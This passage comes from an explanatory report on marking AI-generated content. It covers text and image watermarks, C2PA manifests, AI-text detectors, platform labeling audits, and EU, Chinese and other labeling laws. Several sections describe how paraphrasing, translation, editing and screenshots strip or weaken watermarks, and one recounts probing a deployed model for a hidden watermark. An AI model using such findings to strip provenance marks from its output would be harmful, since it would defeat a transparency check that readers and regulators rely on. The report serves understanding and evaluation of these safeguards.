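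After Anthropic announced its watermark, many users objected that it would damage code. In this test, the watermark made no measurable difference to whether Gemma's programs worked, but Llama's success rate fell by 3.1 percentage points. The larger problem was that the detector couldn't identify most of the code. Nemecek and colleagues used the simplest detector, which averages the digits, and a trained detector might do better.

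The green-list test had a much higher detection rate, even with a much stricter threshold. This is partly because it used an older, smaller model and a strong boost, which changes the model's probabilities. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger or more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer next tokens, and that training on human feedback can reduce variety further. Better models may therefore be harder to watermark.

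"The drug works in adults" has only five words, and even the version of the green-list method that bans red tokens completely needs 16 tokens to reach a z of 4. Running a detector on that sentence on the clinic page would therefore show almost nothing about its origin, even though the clinic copied it exactly.

### What a text watermark covers

A watermark applies to the words a model chose, wherever the ideas came from. If a person writes an article in Spanish and Claude translates it into English, Claude picks every English word, so the translation carries a watermark. If Claude only corrects the punctuation, it may make too few changes for the watermark to be detectable. Anthropic says its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited.

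A watermark is therefore evidence about wording, not content. The summary would have no watermark after the nurse rewrote it, while the translated article would have one even if every claim in it came from its human author.

### Who marks text, and who can check it

Google has used the SynthID-Text watermark in Gemini since 2024. Anthropic uses a version of the same method, and its models launched since 2 August 2026 have had it from the start. Anthropic has also been adding it to earlier models, and the list in its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now goes back to Claude Opus 3. On six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control randomness.

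OpenAI announced its own text-watermarking method, textGrain, on 5 October 2026. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (2026), the company planned to introduce it for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU within weeks. Developers elsewhere can switch it on for some models. In OpenAI's tests, the detector identified about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token passages on subjects such as psychology, with a false positive rate of 1%. The detection rates were much lower for mathematics. OpenAI also reports that textGrain did at least as well as SynthID-Text in the company's tests. The rates Nemecek and colleagues found for SynthID-Text can't be used to check this, because they come from different models and texts.

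Each provider has its own key, so Anthropic's detector can't detect text from ChatGPT. Access is also limited. Anthropic offers its detector to eligible organizations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, and to some businesses that need to check their own Claude output. OpenAI is starting with approved researchers and expert organizations. The 63-year-old patient's doctor would probably have no way to test the clinic page.

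This restriction is partly a choice. Nemecek and colleagues describe schemes that let anyone check a watermark with a public key but not forge one. They also describe watermarks that carry a message, such as a model version or an account number. The published version of SynthID-Text carries no message, and Anthropic says its watermark can't identify a user. But a company could identify a customer without a message by giving each customer a different key and checking which key matches the text. Outsiders can't tell whether a company does this, so Nemecek and colleagues call for independent audits of how companies manage their keys.

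Even finding out whether a model has a watermark is difficult without the key. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried to do this for Claude using a published test, in which the model must copy a sentence ending in certain digits and then add a random word from a list of four. If a watermark depends on the preceding tokens, changing the digits should shift the choice of word in a consistent way. Using ten initial versions of the test, Desyatirikov found no such shift on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic lists as watermarked.

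One possible reason is that SynthID-Text skips the watermark when the preceding tokens have appeared before. If the software counts the prompt as earlier text, asking a model to copy from the prompt turns off the watermark in the text that the test checks. Desyatirikov reproduced this failure on an open model, though it is unknown whether Claude works this way.

A new version of the test showed Claude a 40-digit number with spaces and asked it to write the number without them, so that the unspaced digits hadn't appeared before. On Fable, the share of answers with the model's favorite word then varied by up to 57 percentage points depending on the last digit. The range was 7 points on Haiku 4.5 and 12 on Sonnet 5, neither of which had a watermark at the time. However, Fable refused 44% of the requests, and more often for some digits than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules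 set beforehand.

By November, Anthropic listed both comparison models as watermarked, and Desyatirikov tested them again. Sonnet 5's range had risen to 47 points, in a pattern much like Fable's, and the model refused nothing. Haiku 4.5 still showed almost no effect. An open model without a watermark had also produced a range of 59 points, so a large range alone doesn't prove that a model is watermarked. The change in Sonnet 5 is better evidence, and Desyatirikov considers a watermark the most plausible explanation. Only Anthropic's detector could confirm that Fable's answers carry one.

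### Signed metadata

Signed metadata can hold much more information than a watermark. The main standard, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, stores the metadata in a manifest, a structured record usually embedded in the file.

A manifest contains assertions, which are statements about the file, for example that an AI model generated it or that someone cropped it. One assertion ties the manifest to the file by including a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If anyone changes a single pixel of an image, its hash no longer matches the one in the manifest. Another part, the claim, lists the hashes of the assertions, and the software or company that made the manifest signs the claim with a private key. Someone who opens the file can then check who signed the claim and whether the file or the assertions have changed since.

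OpenAI has attached these records to images since 2024, starting with DALL·E 3. Anthropic attaches them to supported files that Claude produces, including PNG and JPEG images, and offers a free tool for reading them. The tool is open to everyone, unlike Anthropic's text detector.

A manifest can also list ingredients, the earlier files that went into the new one. An ingredient might be the file that someone edited, one part of a collage, or material that someone gave to an AI model. If an ingredient has its own manifest, the new manifest can include it. Suppose the clinic in the drug example had made a leaflet from the AI summary, and both programs had recorded their ingredients:

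```
Clinic leaflet
   signed by:   the clinic's design software
   bound to:    hash of the leaflet
   ingredient:  AI summary
                   signed by:   the assistant's provider
                   bound to:    hash of the summary
                   ingredient:  trial report, first version
                                   bound to:  hash of the report
```

The ingredient list is a dependency record. Like Tether's links, it connects each item to the exact versions of the material it depends on. C2PA's checking procedure follows the list recursively, testing each ingredient's own ingredients. If the journalist's article had carried a similar record, the second assistant could have traced both items to one trial report and counted them as one source. The report's hash would also have shown that they came from the version before the correction.

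However, the list only covers whole files. It would link the leaflet to the trial report, but not the sentence about adults to the passage that limits the finding to people under 50. It also wouldn't show that the report influenced the leaflet, since a designer can add a file to a project and hardly use it. If someone at the clinic retyped the sentence into an empty document, the software would have no ingredient to record.

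Providers don't have to use everything the standard allows. Anthropic describes its credential as a small note that Claude made or processed the file. That note helps identify machine-made images, but it doesn't include the ancestry that the second assistant needed.

### Manifests for plain text

An image file can store a manifest alongside the picture, but a sentence pasted into a message has no obvious place for one. Version 2.4 of the C2PA standard describes three methods for text, which PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* implements. A web page's HTML can contain a manifest or link to one. Structured text, such as program code, can hold one in a comment block. Unstructured text can hold one as a string of invisible characters.

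These characters are variation selectors, which are normally used to select a particular form of the preceding character. Unicode, the standard for encoding the world's writing systems, has 256 of them, and a byte has 256 possible values, so each selector can stand for one byte. A manifest of 5,000 bytes would add about 5,000 invisible characters to "The drug works in adults." In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, Constable and Hadley (2026) told the committee that maintains Unicode about the scheme but did not recommend a response.

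Software can also keep the manifest in an outside repository, which C2PA's guidance allows when a format can't hold a manifest. This leaves the text unchanged, but a reader then needs some way to find the right record.

Hidden characters and statistical watermarks are easy to confuse because readers can't see either. Anthropic adds no hidden characters to Claude's text, which anyone can confirm by inspecting the text one character at a time. That inspection would also reveal a C2PA manifest embedded in the text, but not a statistical watermark, which uses a key to favor some words over others.

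### Watermarks in images and audio

An image contains far more data than a sentence, so small changes to many pixels can carry a watermark that viewers don't notice. Google's SynthID for images works this way, and its audio version changes the sound itself. Neither uses the word tournaments of SynthID-Text.

OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains why the company puts both SynthID watermarks and C2PA manifests on its images. A manifest can include details such as who signed it and how the image changed, but it is lost when someone takes a screenshot. A watermark holds less information but is more likely to remain in the screenshot. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) reports that the EU's voluntary code on marking AI content also acknowledges that no single technique is reliable enough.

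OpenAI lets the public check images and audio for both kinds of signal. If its tool finds neither, it doesn't rule out OpenAI as the source, because the file may have lost its marks.

### Logs, fingerprints and visible labels

A provider can also leave its output unmarked, keep a copy, and later search its records for a match to a given text. Unlike a watermark, this works even when the model had no choice of words, but a match may be weak evidence that the text came from the model. The first assistant's log might contain "The drug works in adults," but a person could easily write the same five words independently.

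Dathathri and colleagues object that such a log would have to store every interaction with the model, which threatens users' privacy, and that checking text from several companies would require the companies to coordinate. The log would contain less readable material if it stored fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from the content, instead of full copies. A cryptographic hash can find only exact copies, because any edit to the content changes the hash completely. Perceptual fingerprints are similar for similar images, so they can match a resized copy but may also match a different image that looks much the same.

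Visible labels are the simplest method. A writer can put "AI-generated" above a text, and ChatGPT will add a visible OpenAI watermark to an image if the user asks for one. Readers can see these labels without a key or software. But a label typed by hand has no signature, so its reliability depends on the person who added it.

### Detecting AI writing without a mark

AI-text detectors such as Pangram look for signs of machine writing in the text itself. Some are classifiers trained on many examples of human and machine text to tell the two apart. Others use a language model to measure how predictable each token is, since models tend to choose tokens to which they assign a high probability. Classifiers can also pick up habits of phrasing. Anthropic mentions, for example, that AI models overuse the word "quietly" and the construction "this isn't [X], it's [Y]."

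These detectors can work on text from any model, including one whose developer refuses to add a watermark. But their error rates depend on who wrote the text. With a green-list watermark, chance determines how many green tokens a person will use, so the detector's false-positive rate can be calculated. A classifier's developer has to measure the rate on samples of human writing, and it may be higher for people whose writing differs from those samples. Non-native English speakers, for example, may use a smaller vocabulary, which makes their sentences more predictable and therefore more like a machine's.

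Detectors can also become outdated as models learn to write more like people. OpenAI withdrew its classifier in 2023 because of low accuracy. That failure is little evidence against watermark detectors, which look for a deliberately added signal.

### Marks that pass from parent to offspring

Most of these marks record who made an item but not what it came from. C2PA ingredients do record what an item came from, but in metadata that can be separated from the file. *On the Origin of Synthetic Information by Means of Steganographic Inheritance* (Chang and Echizen, 2026) proposes hiding the record of descent inside the content itself through steganography, the practice of concealing a message in something that looks ordinary.

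When an AI system makes a new image from an existing one, software calculates a short code from the original, typically 64 bits long, and hides it in the new image. To find the original later, someone extracts the hidden code and compares it with codes calculated from candidate images. The closest match is the likely original, but if no candidate is close enough, the system reports no match.

An unrelated image should agree with the extracted trait on about 32 of the 64 bits by chance. If the software recovers 90% of the bits correctly, the true parent should agree on about 58. With N candidates including the true parent, Chang and Echizen give the probability that the parent ranks first as:

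```
sum over k of:  P(parent agrees on k bits) × P(an unrelated image agrees on fewer than k)^(N − 1)
```

The second factor appears N − 1 times because the parent has to rank above every other candidate. The formula assumes that the other images' codes are independent of the parent's, which may not hold when the images are closely related.

Chang and Echizen tested the system only on images. They started with 100 photographs and used three kinds of AI editing to change their style, replace part of the scene or alter the season. Over three generations, this produced a collection of 1,600 images, including the originals. If nobody edited the images afterwards, the system identified the parent almost perfectly with each of the five ways of calculating a trait.

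The choice of identifying trait mattered more once images changed. A cryptographic hash reliably identified a parent image only while its file was unchanged, because even a slight edit produced a different hash. Perceptual fingerprints tolerated such edits but produced more false matches between images from the same family.

The method works only if the system that makes the offspring supports it. It identifies only the direct parent. To identify a grandparent, someone has to find the parent first and extract its trait, so one missing image can make earlier ancestors impossible to trace.

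For the drug example, an inherited mark would be more useful than an ordinary watermark. The first assistant would hide the trial report's trait in its summary, and the clinic and the journalist would copy the trait along with the words. The second assistant could then detect that both passages came from the same source. But 64 bits are hard to hide in so little text. "The drug works in adults" would have to carry about 13 bits per word, so the first assistant would need around 7,000 equally suitable alternatives for each word. A longer summary would have more room, but Chang and Echizen leave text, audio and video to future work.

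## Do the marks survive copying, editing and imitation?

An exact copy of a watermarked text keeps its watermark, because the watermark lies in the choice of words. Editing weakens it. The 200-token text in the earlier example had 130 green tokens and a z of 4.24. Suppose an editor replaces half of it, and the new tokens are green only as often as chance predicts. The 100 surviving tokens include about 65 green ones and the 100 new tokens about 50, which makes 115:

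```
z = (115 − 100) / 7.07 ≈ 2.12
```

About 1 in 60 unmarked texts would score that high, which is too many to conclude confidently that a text is marked. A longer text can make up for the loss, since a little over 700 tokens with the same proportion of green tokens would reach a z of 4.

This calculation assumes that the editor replaces one continuous half. The green list for each token depends on the token before it, so changing one token also spoils the test for the next. If the editor replaces half the tokens at random, only about a quarter of the tokens in the text are original and still follow their original neighbor, and z drops to about 1.06. SynthID-Text used the four preceding tokens in its published experiments, so a token keeps its signal only if it and all four survive. With half the tokens replaced at random, 1 in 32 tokens keeps its signal.

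### Paraphrase and translation

A paraphrase changes most of the words at once. In *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings*, Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder (2026) generated 200-token passages with a small model and had a more capable model paraphrase or translate them. They set each detector to flag 1% of unmarked English texts.

| Watermark | Unaltered | Paraphrased | Translated into German | Translated into French |
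|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 99.9% | 19.9% | 2.7% | 1.9% |
| SynthID-Text | 99.9% | 42.3% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| DEW | 99.9% | 54.3% | 52.1% | 29.9% |

DEW, the researchers' own method, gives similar boosts to words with similar meanings, so a synonym or a translated word often keeps part of the signal. The stronger signal comes with a loss of quality, as judged by another model, which chose unmarked passages over marked ones by a net 10.8 percentage points for DEW and by only 0.2 points for SynthID-Text. The translation figures are also less certain than they look, because Schäfer and colleagues didn't measure how often the detectors flag unmarked German or French.

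The kind of rewriting strongly affects whether a watermark survives. *AliMark* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine watermarks against four paraphrasing programs. In one set of tests on web text, the detector for SynthID-Text found 37–44% of passages after programs had reworded them sentence by sentence. It found only 3–6% after programs had reworked the whole text, often splitting or merging sentences.

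Li and colleagues' method, AliMark, puts the signal in the meaning of whole sentences. The model writes up to 64 versions of its next sentence, and the software keeps one whose meaning best matches a secret pattern. The detector tries merging and splitting sentences to undo any splits and merges introduced by paraphrasing. After the heavier rewriting, the detector found 29–60% of the marked texts, depending on the model and the material. These tests, like those of Schäfer and colleagues, used small models.

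Research on watermarks similar to the one Anthropic announced for Claude has found that light editing leaves most of the signal, while thorough rewriting removes much or all of it. After the announcement, some users complained that anyone could remove the watermark and others that it was impossible to escape. Nemecek and colleagues point out that both complaints can't be true, and the research supports neither. A program that supposedly removed Claude's watermark collected more than 10,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

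### Short and mixed texts

People often want to check a single paragraph or a social media post. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested a new watermark on two models, again allowing 1% false positives. The detector found 54% and 49% of marked texts at 100 tokens, but only 33% and 25% at 50 tokens.

Longer documents often mix human and machine writing. Under the same assumptions as before, a 3,200-token document in which a model wrote one quarter would get a z of 4.24, the same as a 200-token document that the model wrote entirely. One score for a whole document therefore doesn't show how much of it is machine-made. *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (2026) tries to find the places where the signal survives, which is difficult after human editing because those places may be few and scattered.

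### What happens to signed metadata after an upload

Screenshots lose signed metadata, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that re-encoding and most uploads remove it too. A platform can still read the metadata during the upload and show users a label, so auditors have checked both the files and the labels.

Washington Post reporters posted one video from OpenAI's video generator Sora on eight platforms (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). All eight removed the manifest. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip was altered or synthetic, and viewers had to open the description to see this. Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran a larger audit in October 2025, with 516 posts on five platforms. The platforms correctly labeled 169 (33%).

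Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos. LinkedIn and Pinterest labeled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105 images. Part of the problem was that companies recorded AI origin in different places. According to *AI disclosure on social media*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, Meta's image generator used an ordinary metadata field, while Google and OpenAI used C2PA manifests. LinkedIn recognized everything from Google and OpenAI but nothing from Meta, apparently because it read the manifests and not the field.

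The latest audit, *Drowning in AI Slop* by Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), found higher labeling rates. They made 17 files with ten AI tools and uploaded them to four platforms, which labeled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%). Instagram labeled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8. Fifteen of the files had machine-readable signals, so the platforms could have identified many of the files they missed. Instagram's much better result may partly reflect the different files in this audit.

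Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded the posts. The platforms had removed most of the original signals, but those that OpenAI's and Google's checking tools can read had survived, probably because both tools look for watermarks in the picture itself. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) suggests using such a watermark to point to a stored copy of the manifest, so software can recover the full record after a platform strips it from the file.

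Labels were less common on posts by ordinary users. Rijsbosch and colleagues searched for words such as "war" and "flood" and found 43 realistic fakes, of which 14 had a platform label. They counted only posts with clear signs of generation or manipulation, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. Some users may have removed the original signals before posting, whereas the uploaded test files still had them.

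Even an intact mark is useful only to someone who can check it. In August 2026, Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* examined 13 companies and found no dedicated public detector for seven of them. Only one of the detectors it found recognized all of its own company's test images.

### Marks that point to the wrong source

A watermark that survives editing can also mark text that the model never wrote. Suppose a marked summary of 400 tokens has 260 green tokens, which gives a z-score of 6. If someone changes "under 50" to "over 50," the edit affects at most two of the detector's tests, and the z-score stays at 5.8 or above. The detector would still attribute the summary to the provider's model, although a person had reversed its most important detail.

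The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) describes a trade-off between robustness and resistance to forgery. A robust mark stays in the text after someone alters it, so the altered text can be wrongly attributed to the provider. Marks that nobody can forge are easy to remove. Signed metadata, for example, is reliable while it is attached to the text, but anyone can delete it.

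Green lists involve a similar trade-off. If the lists never change, editing one word doesn't affect how the detector tests the next, so the watermark is harder to remove. But an outsider can work out the lists more easily by studying marked text, and anyone who knows them could write a text that the detector attributes to the model.

A watermark can be designed to reveal edits. In *Detecting Post-generation Edits to Watermarked LLM Outputs via Combinatorial Watermarking*, Xie, Siddeek and colleagues (2025) divide the vocabulary into groups and make the model choose from them in a fixed pattern. A break in the pattern suggests that someone has edited the text at that point.

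Signed metadata can mislead people even when nobody breaks the signature. Anyone can paste the Content Credentials logo onto an image that has no manifest. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) adds that C2PA's check ignores certain parts of a file, so someone may be able to change other metadata in a signed image without making the check fail.

### How many flags are wrong?

AI-text detectors that don't rely on marks sometimes flag human writing as AI-generated. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) tested several of them with the false-positive rate limited to 0.5%. Pangram remained effective at this limit, while the others missed much more AI text.

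A false-positive rate of 0.5% doesn't mean that 0.5% of flags are wrong. The share of wrong flags also depends on how many of the texts are machine-made. Suppose a university checks 20,000 essays with a detector that finds 90% of AI-written essays and flags 0.5% of human ones:

| Essays written by AI | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 180 | 99 | 35% |
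| 10% | 1,800 | 90 | 4.8% |
| 50% | 9,000 | 50 | 0.6% |

If few students use AI, more than a third of those the detector flags did not use it. The same arithmetic applies to watermark detectors. At a z of 4, the green-list detector should wrongly flag fewer than one of the 20,000 essays. But OpenAI's published detection rates for textGrain allow 1% false positives, which would mean 10,000 wrong flags for every million human texts. Nemecek and colleagues report that in 2024 OpenAI cited the number of wrong flags at scale as one reason for not releasing an earlier watermark. They also found that no provider had published how it calibrates its working detector.

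A detector with a low false-positive rate can still miss a lot of AI text. The research group Epoch AI tested three detectors on writing by 99 authors and on AI text, including imitations that models wrote after seeing five passages by an author. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reports that the detectors caught nearly all the text from simple prompts but missed the imitations far more often. Scientific writing was the hardest to flag correctly.

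The University of Florida's *Commercial AI text detectors lack robustness for high stakes environments* (2026) reports that after a simple change to a language model, commercial detectors could no longer tell its text from human writing. The computer scientist Patrick Traynor argues that universities and publishers therefore shouldn't use the detectors to decide cases that could end someone's career. Pangram's good results are compatible with these failures, because a detector can work well on ordinary AI text and still fail when someone has deliberately changed the style.

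### Content that never had a mark

Some models produce no marks. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters, and run it privately. The software normally adds a text watermark as it picks each token, so people who run a model themselves can usually turn watermarking off, as Schäfer and colleagues note. Ferrara (2026) makes the same point about images and video in *The Generative AI Paradox*. Watermarks can work well where one organization controls the whole process, but they don't cover anything made outside it.

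*Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) concludes that a watermark can be evidence that a model that adds watermarks wrote a text, but that its absence can't confirm that a person did. A hypothetical collection of 1,000 texts shows how much stronger the evidence from a detected watermark can be than the evidence from a missing one. People wrote 500 of the texts and AI systems wrote the other 500, of which 300 came from models that add watermarks. The detector finds 240 of those 300 (80%) and wrongly flags 5 of the human texts (1%).

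| | AI texts | Human texts | Share written by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector finds a mark | 240 | 5 | 98% |
| Detector finds no mark | 260 | 495 | 34% |

Finding a mark raises the probability of AI writing from 50% to 98%, but finding none lowers it only to 34%. If someone had paraphrased all the marked texts and the detector found 42% of them, as it did for SynthID-Text, finding no mark would lower it only to 43%. Finding no mark is even weaker evidence when a writer has a reason to hide AI use, because that writer is more likely to choose an unmarked model or rewrite the text.

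### When the claim travels without the mark

A better watermark could survive more editing, but it would be lost when someone restates a claim in new words, as the nurse did by rewriting the summary from scratch. Anthropic acknowledges that a complete rewrite removes its watermark and adds that it is then arguable whether the text is still AI-generated. That is a fair point about the wording, but rewriting the claim doesn't make it any less wrong for the patient.

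Putting the watermark in the meaning of sentences, as AliMark does, doesn't solve this, because its detector adds up evidence from many sentences and a person may repeat only one claim. A detector that responded to the claim itself would wrongly attribute the mistake to the assistant when someone else made it independently. For example, another doctor could misread the trial report and conclude that the drug works in adults.

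Supporters of marking can reply that it only has to work for most unaltered content. Many people copy AI text or post AI images without trying to hide the source, and marks can identify much of this material. Rijsbosch and colleagues conclude that platform labels, though incomplete, already tell users about AI content on a large scale. Marks can also help when they don't settle where a file came from. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that a conflict between a file's content and its signed history gives a reviewer a specific reason to investigate.

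This reply is convincing for deciding whether a particular text or image is machine-made, but weaker for tracing a claim. Suppose the clinic had copied a long, watermarked summary word for word, while the journalist rewrote it. A detector would probably flag the clinic page but not the article. The patient's doctor might then take the article for a separate human report that confirmed the AI summary, when both came from the same mistake.

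## What do laws require to be marked or recorded?

Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required companies to mark most of the content their AI systems generate and to label some of it visibly. China has enforced similar rules since September 2025. Both sets of rules concern whether an AI system made or altered an item, and require little record of the sources behind it.

### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

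Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, imposes transparency duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system professionally. For example, OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, and a newspaper that uses ChatGPT to write articles is a deployer. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties under the article.

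The European Commission's *Article 50* requires providers of AI systems to put a detectable, machine-readable mark on the audio, images, video and text their systems generate. The marks must be reliable, work across different systems and withstand alteration, as far as technically feasible. Providers must also make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious.

Deployers have to tell the audience when images, audio or video are deepfakes, meaning AI-made or AI-altered content that someone could take for authentic. They also have to disclose when text that informs the public on matters of public interest, such as politics or public health, is AI-generated or AI-altered. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that a deployer can't rely on the provider's hidden mark for this, because people must be able to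 notice the disclosure without special tools.

Under Article 50, providers don't have to mark output when the system only helps with standard editing, or when it doesn't substantially change the user's material or its meaning. If a deepfake belongs to an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, the deployer may disclose it in a way that doesn't spoil the work, for instance in the credits. Deployers don't have to label public-interest text if it has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The article also has exemptions for police work that the law authorizes.

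The duties apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to add marks and detectors. Anthropic's schedule for watermarking its newer and older models fits these dates. Some companies that had no public detector in Indicator's August audit may also have been using the extra time. Content generated before 2 August needs no mark, but a public-interest text generated in July and published in September does need a label.

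A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. National authorities do most of the enforcement.

### Editing, summarizing and reviewing

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give examples of what the exemptions cover. The Guidelines treat correcting grammar, transcribing a conversation and translating a text as minor changes that need no mark, but summarizing a text does need one, as does rewriting it in a way that changes its style, structure and meaning. The Guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the law.

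These categories don't match the text that can be identified by a watermark, since Claude's translations carry one even though the law doesn't require it. They also don't measure damage to a claim, because a bad translation can leave out an age limit too.

The Guidelines also exempt source code, an agent's intermediate reasoning, and messages that pass only between machines, unseen by people. The exemption for code avoids requiring marks where watermarks work badly. The exemption for messages between machines matters more for tracing, because agents in the research systems that Hirsch and colleagues studied lost citations as they passed notes to one another. If nobody reads those notes, they need no mark, but the final report needs one.

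The exemption for reviewed text is stricter than the wording of Article 50 might suggest. According to the European Commission, someone with relevant knowledge must examine the substance of the text and check the facts. A spell-check or a review by another AI system isn't enough. The exemption no longer applies if someone uses AI to make substantive changes after the editor has approved the text. The person or organization responsible should also publish contact details.

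### The Code of Practice

Article 50 doesn't prescribe a marking technique. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), published in its final version on 10 June 2026, sets out a voluntary way to comply. Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reports that the Commission approved the code as adequate on 8 July.

The Code generally requires both signed metadata and a watermark for images, audio, video and text in files that can hold metadata. Plain text needs only a watermark, and only if it is at least about 200 tokens long. The Code doesn't require metadata for plain text on the grounds that plain text can't carry any, and it doesn't require C2PA's method of embedding it with invisible characters.

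*Code Of Practice On Transparency Of AI-Generated Content* (Fishley, 2026) describes the December 2025 draft, which let providers use fingerprints or logs where neither metadata nor watermarks were reliable, as with text. In the final version, fingerprints and logs are optional, and a provider can't comply by using them alone. The system therefore depends less on stored copies of people's conversations, but no required method covers short text.

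Providers who sign the Code must offer a detector, normally for free. They may restrict the detector for plain text to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, because its results are less reliable. The Code therefore permits Anthropic's and OpenAI's limits on access.

The Code offers deployers a free EU icon with the letters "AI," which they can combine with "generated" or "modified." On a text, they can place the icon near the headline. Bontcheva and colleagues state that such a label is meant to indicate the content's artificial origin, not whether it is trustworthy.

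The European Commission's *Strong backing for the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026) lists 95 signatories for the section on marking and 192 for the section on labels. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the section on marking. The signatories of the section on labels include Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and several news sites. xAI, which launched Grokipedia, isn't on the list.

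A company that hasn't signed the Code of Practice must still obey Article 50. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) warns that such companies may have to compare their own measures with the Code's and answer more requests for information. Signing therefore mainly makes it easier to show compliance.

### Would more labels confuse people?

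Google signed the Code but criticized the growing number of rules. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026) argues that regulation is becoming more complex while the technology is still developing. Massin writes that people will find it harder to get the context they need if overlapping AI labels and legal notices flood online content.

Gulf News' *Europe rolls out strict AI labelling regime to combat online disinformation* (2026) includes a reply to the critics from Ashley Casovan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals, who said that people often call new compliance rules very difficult to implement, and then "we figure these things out." That is a reasonable answer to companies worried about the work, but it doesn't address Massin's point about confused readers.

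Most of the marks the Code requires are invisible, so they add no clutter, and a shared icon could replace many different company labels. In user tests across several EU countries, icons with a word such as "modified" were clearer and easier to notice than icons without one. But the tests Bontcheva and colleagues describe compared icon designs, so they don't show how people would respond to a page full of icons.

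The exemption for reviewed text also limits the number of labels, but it means readers can't tell whether an unlabelled article came from a person or from an AI system whose output an editor checked. The law allows this because its main purpose for such text is to ensure that someone takes responsibility for it.

### China's duty on platforms

Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reports that China began requiring visible and hidden labels for AI-generated content on 1 September 2025 and prohibited tampering with them. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *China released new measures for labelling AI-generated and synthetic content* (2025), the hidden label goes in the file's metadata and includes details such as the provider's name and a number for the content. Users can ask a provider for a copy without the visible label.

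The biggest difference from the EU concerns platforms. Under the AI Act, a platform that only distributes other people's content isn't a deployer, so the Commission merely encourages it to preserve marks. (The EU's Digital Services Act separately requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks such as AI-generated disinformation.) In China, platforms have to look for the hidden labels and tell viewers what they find. Inside Privacy's *China releases new labeling requirements for AI-generated content* describes three levels of certainty:

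- If the platform finds a hidden label, it treats the content as confirmed to be AI-generated.
- If it finds none but a user reports the content as AI-generated, it labels the content as possibly AI-generated.
- If nobody has reported the content but a visible label or other evidence points to AI, it labels the content as suspected.

This addresses a problem that auditors found on Western platforms, which often ignored marks they could have read. It also tells viewers how strong the evidence is. However, once a screenshot has removed the metadata, the platform has only user reports and other clues. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* reports that the rules don't require detection of unmarked AI content.

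Chinese platforms also add their own metadata, including the level of certainty and the platform's name or a content number. To keep costs down, the hidden label retains only the most recent platform, rather than a full record of where the item has been. If a video passed through five platforms, its label would name only the fifth.

The Chinese official quoted by Geopolitechs says the rules have noticeably reduced disinformation, but this is a regulator's assessment of its own policy. OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* notes that the rules make someone liable at every stage, from the model's developer to the end user, and questions whether such comprehensive rules work in practice.

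### India, South Korea and California

India, South Korea and some US states have also started to regulate AI-generated content, according to The Nation (Thailand). India's rules for internet companies, changed in February 2026, now require labels and, where feasible, permanent metadata on realistic synthetic images, audio and video. Large social media platforms must ask users whether their uploads are synthetic and use technical means to check the answers.

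South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to tell users that a product uses generative AI and to label its output. California's AI Transparency Act requires providers with more than a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures in images, audio and video and to offer a free detector. From 2027, large platforms in California will also have to look for such disclosures and show them to users.

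| | Machine-readable mark | Duty on platforms | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Required | None under the AI Act | Covered, with exemptions |
| China | Required, along with a visible label | Read hidden labels and flag suspected content | Covered |
| India | Required where feasible, along with a visible label | Large platforms ask uploaders and check | Not covered |
| South Korea | One permitted form of label | None under the AI Basic Act | Covered |
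| California | Required of large providers | Read and show origin data from 2027 | Not covered |

The Indian and Californian rules don't cover text, so they wouldn't apply to anything in the drug example. They address the risk that someone mistakes a fake scene for a real one, not the risk that a clinic's website leaves out an age limit.

### Which steps in the drug example need a mark?

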